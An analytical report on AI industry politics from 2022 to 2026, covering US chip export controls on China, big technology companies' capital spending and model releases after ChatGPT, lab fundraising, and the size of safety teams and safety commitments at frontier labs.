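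President Joe Biden's administration was already moving to tighten controls on chip sales to China before October. In August 2022 it told Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its two most powerful chips to China. In September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The earlier aim had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

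### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and for which countries and buyers. It also decides how to treat applications. Under a presumption of denial it refuses almost all of them, and under case-by-case review it may approve those that meet its conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identifies advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second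 or more. The data-speed condition mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between them waste time.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | First needed a licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | August 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 |
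| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | At launch |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | At launch |

The 2022 rule also restricted exports of the machines that factories need to make advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting such production in China. BIS reaches foreign chipmakers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make other essential machines, adopted their own restrictions in 2023 after the United States asked them to.

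BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls, arguing that China could use advanced chips to develop weapons and improve military planning. It also said China could use them to monitor its own population. These are dangers from a rival's use of AI, and BIS did not cite accidents or loss of human control.

### Tightening under Biden

Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links between its chips. The H800 could calculate as fast as the H100, but its link speed of 400 gigabytes a second put it outside the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap in 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which dropped the link-speed condition. The new rule also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips, and required licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese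 companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below a lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than for training them.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its reach over foreign-made equipment through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

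Biden's last major rule, issued a week before he left office, applied worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted 18 close allies from most limits, continued to bar China and other arms-embargoed countries, and capped most other countries at about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, for advanced closed models. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS presented the rule as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

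Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, under President Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the controls, reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

### Releasing the H20 and H200

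Trump's administration had tightened the controls a month earlier, in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of the risk that a Chinese supercomputer would use it. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China a chip well below America's best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that the concession was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

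In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. For every two chips of a model sold in the United States, at most one could go to China. A separate 25% tariff applied because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

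BIS said the change would help maintain American technological superiority, which is close to the reason it gave for the original ban. Its stated reasons therefore do little to explain why policy changed direction.

### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of this problem on 31 May 2026. Its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had left some exporters unsure whether they still needed licences to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The new guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirmed that they did, because that requirement dated from 2023. But a Chinese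 company could still rent chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, also restricted remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million across one data centre or several linked ones, equal to about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

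The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule and keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

None of its listed changes withdraws the January policy on H200s, so in December 2026 BIS could still approve H200 sales to China case by case, while it presumed denial for more powerful chips. Nvidia was no longer using this route. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but planned no more shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter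 was $115.8 billion, so it gave up about 2% of its sales by stopping. Before the controls, China had accounted for at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue.

### China's response

China retaliated by restricting materials that foreign manufacturers need. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced its last major tightening of controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.

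Rare earths gave China more leverage, because it refines most of the world's supply and manufacturers need them for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. China restricted seven of them in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers soon ran short. On 29 September BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. These covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, which made them similar to the American foreign direct product rule.

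The United States then suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for a year. This was coordination in the strict sense, but it limited the use of economic weapons, not AI development.

The Chinese government also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. In July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible security flaws in the chip. In September it told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model, and by November Chinese officials were requiring state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. China had also put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024. By late 2025, both governments were restricting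 sales of American chips to China. American controls had protected Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition, and Beijing had reasons to keep that protection after Washington offered to allow sales again.

### What DeepSeek showed

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

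Much of the surprise was about cost. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost $5.6 million. The run used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours, priced at $2 each. The $5.6 million left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. It was evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but not that a newcomer could build a similar model for that amount.

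DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model is better evidence of a flaw in the 2022 rule than of a failure of the stricter rule that replaced it. To work around the slow links between H800s, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Scarcity may have made them more inventive, but methods that save compute also help companies with more of it, so R1 did not show that chips no longer matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's main problem, ahead of money.

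People on both sides of the American debate used DeepSeek to support what they already believed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs and made strict export controls more important. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that controls only encouraged China to build its own industry. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China three months after R1's release, then allowed them to resume three months later.

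### Compute, smuggling and the gap in models

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI systems it tracked, and China about 15%. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their purchases. American companies also spent far more on data centres, so export controls account for only part of the gap.

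Restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably had a clearer effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. But some of Huawei's supply came from an enforcement failure, because TSMC had unknowingly made about two million chip components for it through an intermediary.

Smuggling makes any estimate of China's compute uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later found that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be roughly a million chips if all were H100s,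 which each need about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of servers and cooling, or fewer if many were newer models that use more power. If this finding is right, smuggling was a major source of China's advanced compute.

The November rule led customers to delay or cancel $12.58 billion of AI cloud business within about two weeks, according to the same source. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese labs to move training to China and run finished models abroad.

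Chinese models were much closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Labs can copy published methods and train on the outputs of rival models. Compute may matter more for how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run than for whether it can eventually match a given model. The controls seem to have reduced China's computing capacity substantially and delayed its best models by months at most, though no one knows how far ahead Chinese labs would be with unlimited access to advanced chips.

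### Time for safety or a harder race

Supporters argue that if the controls keep Chinese labs further behind, American labs can test their models for longer before releasing them. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to this argument, because in it a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. Amodei has made a similar case for denying chips to China. Because few companies supply the chips, governments can also count them, which could help check compliance with a future agreement.

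American labs mostly compete with each other, which weakens this argument. A seven-month lead over China gives OpenAI little room to be cautious if Anthropic or Google is only weeks behind. The controls do not require American labs to use the extra time for safety, and officials have not usually justified the controls as a way to gain that time. A lead over China would help most if the US government also slowed American labs.

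Critics argue that the controls make a race more likely and an agreement harder. China's government sees them as an attempt to hold back its economy, so American proposals for joint restraint look like another way to preserve a lead. The controls may also increase enmity between rivals, which in Armstrong's model reduces precautions. Smuggled chips and secret domestic production are harder for inspectors to count than chips that Nvidia sells openly. As China makes more of its own chips, the United States has less to offer in return for limits on AI.

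In the 2025 negotiations, Trump's administration used chip access as a bargaining tool to obtain rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. It could have asked for limits on dangerous AI development or for inspections, but there is no sign that it did. The critics are probably right that the controls increased Chinese distrust and sped up China's efforts at self-sufficiency. Their argument is weaker on timing, because China had been subsidising domestic chips since 2014 and would probably have continued without the controls.

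### Who moved the rules

| Date | Change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter | Security officials |
| October 2023 | Tighter | Security officials responding to the H800 |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Tighter | Security officials |
| April 2025 | H20 restricted | Security officials, probably more alert after DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Lobbying by industry and foreign governments |
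| July 2025 | H20 released | Lobbying and trade bargaining |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 released | Lobbying and trade bargaining |
| November 2026 | Tighter | Security officials and Congress, with a scandal affecting the timing |

Officials would probably have closed the loophole in the chip controls in October 2023 even without public attention to AI. The changes closely matched Nvidia's workaround, and officials had been committed to a large lead since 2022. Still, these changes are the strongest case for the influence of public attention. They came a few months after the statements on pausing AI and on extinction, and ChatGPT may well have convinced officials that advanced chips were more valuable than they had thought.

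The loosening is harder to reconcile with public pressure. Trump allowed exports of the H20 and then the H200 to China while Quinnipiac's polls showed Americans growing more pessimistic about AI. Reuters noted that the January easing followed months of lobbying by Huang, who said publicly that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". In 2025 Congress considered a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American customers first, but Nvidia opposed it and legislators left it out of that December's annual defence act. BIS included a weaker version of the requirement in its January rule.

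This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business tends to win when few voters are following an issue. Chip licensing is technical and has little to do with the everyday harms that worried most voters. The legislators who objected were security specialists, and they lost to a company whose chief executive could speak directly to the president.

By November 2026, chip export controls were attracting public attention. Huang resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Four days later, BIS issued the remote-access rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal.

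The scandal probably did more to speed up the rule than to cause it. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to restrict remote access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is unlikely to have drafted such a detailed rule in four days. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. That suggests officials outside the Commerce Department wanted stricter controls and gained influence when Nvidia lost its most effective lobbyist. The publicity that helped them was about smuggling and suspected espionage, and it led to new limits on China's access to chips but none on American AI development.

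## Lab spending and the speed of releases

Google and Microsoft both announced chatbots within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, but total spending by the largest technology companies did not increase until 2024.

### Google's code red and Microsoft's investment

Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, reported that more than a million people had used ChatGPT within six days of its release. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, 9to5Google's summary of the story, said that chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned teams to develop AI products. Tabahriti, in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, cited another Times report that the two founders, who had given up daily management in 2019, had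 met executives to discuss AI strategy.

The Times obtained an internal memo and an audio recording, so the reassignments are well documented. It is less certain how alarmed Google's leaders were. Pichai said on a Times podcast in March 2023 that he had not issued a code red himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails. In 2025 he recalled that ChatGPT's release had excited him. Both remarks came after Google had released its own chatbot, when he had good reason to play down any panic.

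Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also trying to save money, and announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. In its results statement of 2 February, Pichai said that AI was reaching "an inflection point" and that the company was working to lower its costs (Alphabet, 2023).

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model the next day. After Reuters pointed out a factual error about a space telescope in an advertisement for Bard, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. It had been developing a similar chatbot, LaMDA, since at least 2021 but had not offered it as a general product, so public enthusiasm for a rival's product explains the hurry much better than a sudden advance in Google's own technology.

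Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a multi-year investment that press reports put at $10 billion. But it had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal had reported talks about more funding in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. One motive for the 2019 investment was fear of falling behind Google. In an internal email that year, later made public in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned that the company was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. ChatGPT may still have made the 2023 deal larger or quicker.

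### Capital expenditure before and after ChatGPT

Capital expenditure is the money companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The table uses company filings and results statements, some of them obtained through the data vendors Stockopedia and Weiss Ratings. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blog series by Charles Fitzgerald, and the 2026 guidance comes from the series' October instalment (2026).

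| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total ($ billion) | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 25 | 19 | 27 | 132 | |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 156 | +18% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 155 | 0% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 250 | +61% |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 72 | 118 | 416 | +67% |
| 2026 (guidance) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 | +73% to +78% |

Rows may not add up exactly, because of rounding and because the 2023 and 2024 totals come from Platformonomics. Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft's figures, for example, include new long-term leases. Its figures for the early years are also approximate. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the four companies' 2025 spending at $359 billion, $57 billion below the total in the table. None of these figures separates AI from other spending,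 and Amazon's include warehouses.

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, total spending did not grow. Amazon, which had overbuilt its warehouses during the pandemic, spent $11 billion less than in 2022. Meta lowered its plan for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, as Converge Digest reported, and in the end spent $28.1 billion. Alphabet's spending rose by 2%. Only Microsoft, whose data centres ran ChatGPT, raised its spending sharply, by about 45%.

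Construction times explain part of the delay. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) described adding cloud capacity as a multi-year process slowed by permits, grid connections and scarce components. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Much of the spending that executives approved in early 2023 would therefore appear in the figures for 2024 and 2025.

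Spending had also been growing quickly before ChatGPT. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put the combined capital expenditure of these four companies and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020, and Voronoi put it at $162 billion in 2022. If the two sources use similar definitions, spending grew about 29% a year. At 30% a year from 2022, the four companies in the table would have spent about $264 billion in 2024, $343 billion in 2025 and $446 billion in 2026. They actually spent $250 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and they expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. On this estimate, spending did not exceed its earlier trend until 2025.

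National statistics show a similar delay. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings was more than double its pre-ChatGPT trend by the third quarter of 2026. Klein highlighted how fast this spending had risen since the end of 2024. Business investment in software kept growing at its old rate.

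Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at the five companies grew by 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. That rate is a fair description of the boom, but it overstates the change from earlier years because the calculation starts near a low point.

### Chips and training runs

Chip purchases responded sooner than total spending. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The four companies' total spending was flat in 2023, so they probably moved money from other assets into chips. Many other companies were also buying chips. Some of the jump would have happened without ChatGPT, because Nvidia had announced its much faster H100 in March 2022.

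Growth in the compute used to train the largest models did not speed up in the same way. In 2024 Epoch AI compared this compute with its earlier trend. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Growth of four to five times a year from there would give 1–3 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, both within the ranges that the earlier trend predicted.

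GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so it could not have been a response to ChatGPT. Gemini Ultra could have been, but it used no more training compute than the trend implied. The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a modest acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models released after February 2022 grew 4.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8. In November 2026, it still reported a single growth rate for frontier language models, five times a year since 2020.

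This steady trend is the best evidence for the null hypothesis, that labs would have done the same without public attention. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because staying on the trend keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold each year, so a leading training run costs about 43 times as much after three years. The trend might have flattened without money from investors who had seen ChatGPT's popularity.

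Chip sales surged without a matching surge in the largest training runs, which suggests that many of the new chips went to serving users or to labs that were catching up. Attention to ChatGPT probably increased the number of people using AI and companies developing it more than it sped up development of the leading models, at least in the first year.

### Money raised by the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising or retail business to pay for their models, so they depend more on investors. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

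In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major frontier lab to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI had postponed its own offering. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement was to add $26 billion. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's lab xAI earlier in the year, set the previous record when it went public in June. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

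Anthropic sold these shares about two months after lab leaders had called for a slowdown, when warnings about AI agents were still in the news. Investors who paid more than the planned price either did not expect a slowdown or did not think it would hurt Anthropic's profits. Investors were therefore paying very close attention to AI's potential rewards while the public was paying close attention to its risks.

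Labs spend much of this money on compute. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending keeps quadrupling each year, the $107 billion from the offering and the private placement would cover little more than a year. Revenue will pay for some of that compute, but a lab whose spending grows this fast has to keep investors interested.

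### How often labs release models

The next table counts the new general-purpose models that each lab released to the public. It leaves out small versions and revisions that kept an existing name.

| Lab | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Google | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

Releases rose in 2023, fell in 2024 and then nearly tripled. In autumn 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, more than its total for any year in the table. Release counts are a rough measure of speed, because a lab can release the same progress all at once or in several parts. Google could have launched its four models on a single day, since they belonged to one family.

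However, AI progress also got faster. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by six points a year. The extra releases in 2025 therefore reflected real gains as well as marketing.

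Some labs also changed the timing of their releases because of a rival. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Four days later it launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, which it had already planned to release around the end of the month. In December 2025, three years after Google's code red, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fortune added that OpenAI could not risk slowing down because it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

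These episodes fit the definition of racing more closely than the capital expenditure does, because the rival was named, either by Altman or in the code red. But they moved releases only by weeks. Releasing a finished model earlier leaves less time for safety testing but does not speed up the underlying research.

### Chinese companies

ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but Chinese companies reacted almost as quickly as Google. Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, confirmed on 7 February 2023 that it was preparing a chatbot called Ernie Bot. It presented the product on 16 March, and other large Chinese technology companies followed within months.

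Chinese companies have spent much less. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In the third quarter of 2026, the four American companies spent that much in just over three weeks. Spending depended on chip supply as well as enthusiasm. Tencent said in late 2025 that a shortage of AI chips was keeping its capital expenditure below plan.

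### Racing or ordinary investment

Causes other than public attention could explain most of this. Companies build data centres when customers pay for computing and when larger models work better, and both happened. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 36% in 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, and called the opportunity "once in a lifetime". The timing also fits this explanation, since spending rose above its old trend only after reasoning models arrived, two years after public attention first surged.

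But spending has grown much faster than revenue. Alphabet's capital expenditure grew 74% in 2025, while its revenue grew 15%. Its capital expenditure rose from about 10% of revenue in 2023 to 23% in 2025. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The strain was not equal across the companies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening gap between Microsoft and rivals that relied more on capital markets.

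The companies are basing their spending on the revenue they expect, and ChatGPT helped to raise that expectation by showing that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot. Attention from customers and investors probably explains the products of early 2023 and much of the labs' fundraising. Better models and growing sales explain more of the boom in data centres since 2025 than attention does.

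Labs feared their rivals throughout the period, and this fear began before the public was interested in AI. Pichai gave the clearest account of how it affects spending in July 2024, when he told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. A company in a race would reason this way, but so would one that expected a large new market and worried about running short of capacity. Capital expenditure figures cannot separate the two motives, because companies record the same spending whether they build a data centre to beat a rival or to serve paying customers.

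If rivals had begun to hold back together, at least some would have cut their spending plans, but none had done so for that reason by the end of October 2026. The four companies' combined spending guidance for 2026 did fall by up to $5 billion between July and October, because suppliers were late delivering capacity to Microsoft. Amazon and Google both told investors to expect much higher spending in 2027.

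A month or two is too little time to judge whether the September call for a slowdown has affected construction. Cutting back on construction would be expensive in any case. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than twice its 2025 revenue. A lab can still train its next model more slowly under contracts like these, but its owners have a strong reason to want the new capacity in use as soon as it is ready.

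## Safety staff and safety commitments inside the labs

Frontier labs hired safety researchers and published policies for handling dangerous models while spending heavily on chips and data centres. Safety work grew after 2022 but remained a small part of each company, and several labs later weakened the promises most likely to slow them down.

### Counting safety researchers

Labs rarely disclose how many people work on safety, so the available counts come from outsiders and former employees. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* covers the whole field, including universities and non-profits. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates the number at four labs, and a summary by Mentat gives the figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave Fortune an estimate of how many OpenAI staff worked on the long-term dangers of AI.

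| Date | Who was counted | Safety staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Whole field | 300 technical, 100 other | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| Before the 2024 departures | OpenAI, long-term safety only | About 30 | Kokotajlo |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, long-term safety only | About 16 | Kokotajlo |
| 2025 | Whole field | 600 technical, 500 other | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
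| March 2026 | Four labs | About 373, or 3.4% of staff | Olson |

The whole-field figures are intuitive estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The count of technical staff doubled in three years, partly because it added organisations that the 2022 count had missed. A curve fitted to the newer data gives growth of 21% a year. Readers of the analysis thought it undercounted the labs. Its estimate for Google DeepMind was about 30 people, for example, but one reader put the team at more than 40.

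The labs grew much faster than the number of safety staff. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that in 2023 OpenAI went from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Even if the safety count is badly wrong, its growth was probably well below those rates and the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

Olson's estimate included about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500, so roughly 4% worked on safety. Olson and Kokotajlo were almost certainly counting different jobs, so the difference between Olson's 200 and Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years. Someone who blocks scams on ChatGPT, for example, may count as safety staff in one list and not in the other.

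Job advertisements show where the labs wanted to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in the year to March 2026, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These figures do not separate safety research from other research, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

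Publications are no better as a measure. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022, although the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled. That figure covers all authors, not just the labs. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the labs' own publications by title, but OpenAI had only 59 relevant posts in ten years, so a handful could change its safety share for a whole year. The paper also used research papers for Google DeepMind but blog posts for Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies choose what to blog about partly for publicity.

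For compute, the only prominent figure is a promise that OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's safety teams

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after its chief executive signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than humans, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

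OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, while its total kept growing. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that OpenAI did not deliver even that amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic two weeks later. OpenAI also set up a board Safety and Security Committee that month.

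In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 and which had seven staff, according to Intelligibberish. All seven moved to other work in the company. A reorganisation can leave the same people doing the same research, so team closures are weaker evidence of neglect than the missing compute is.

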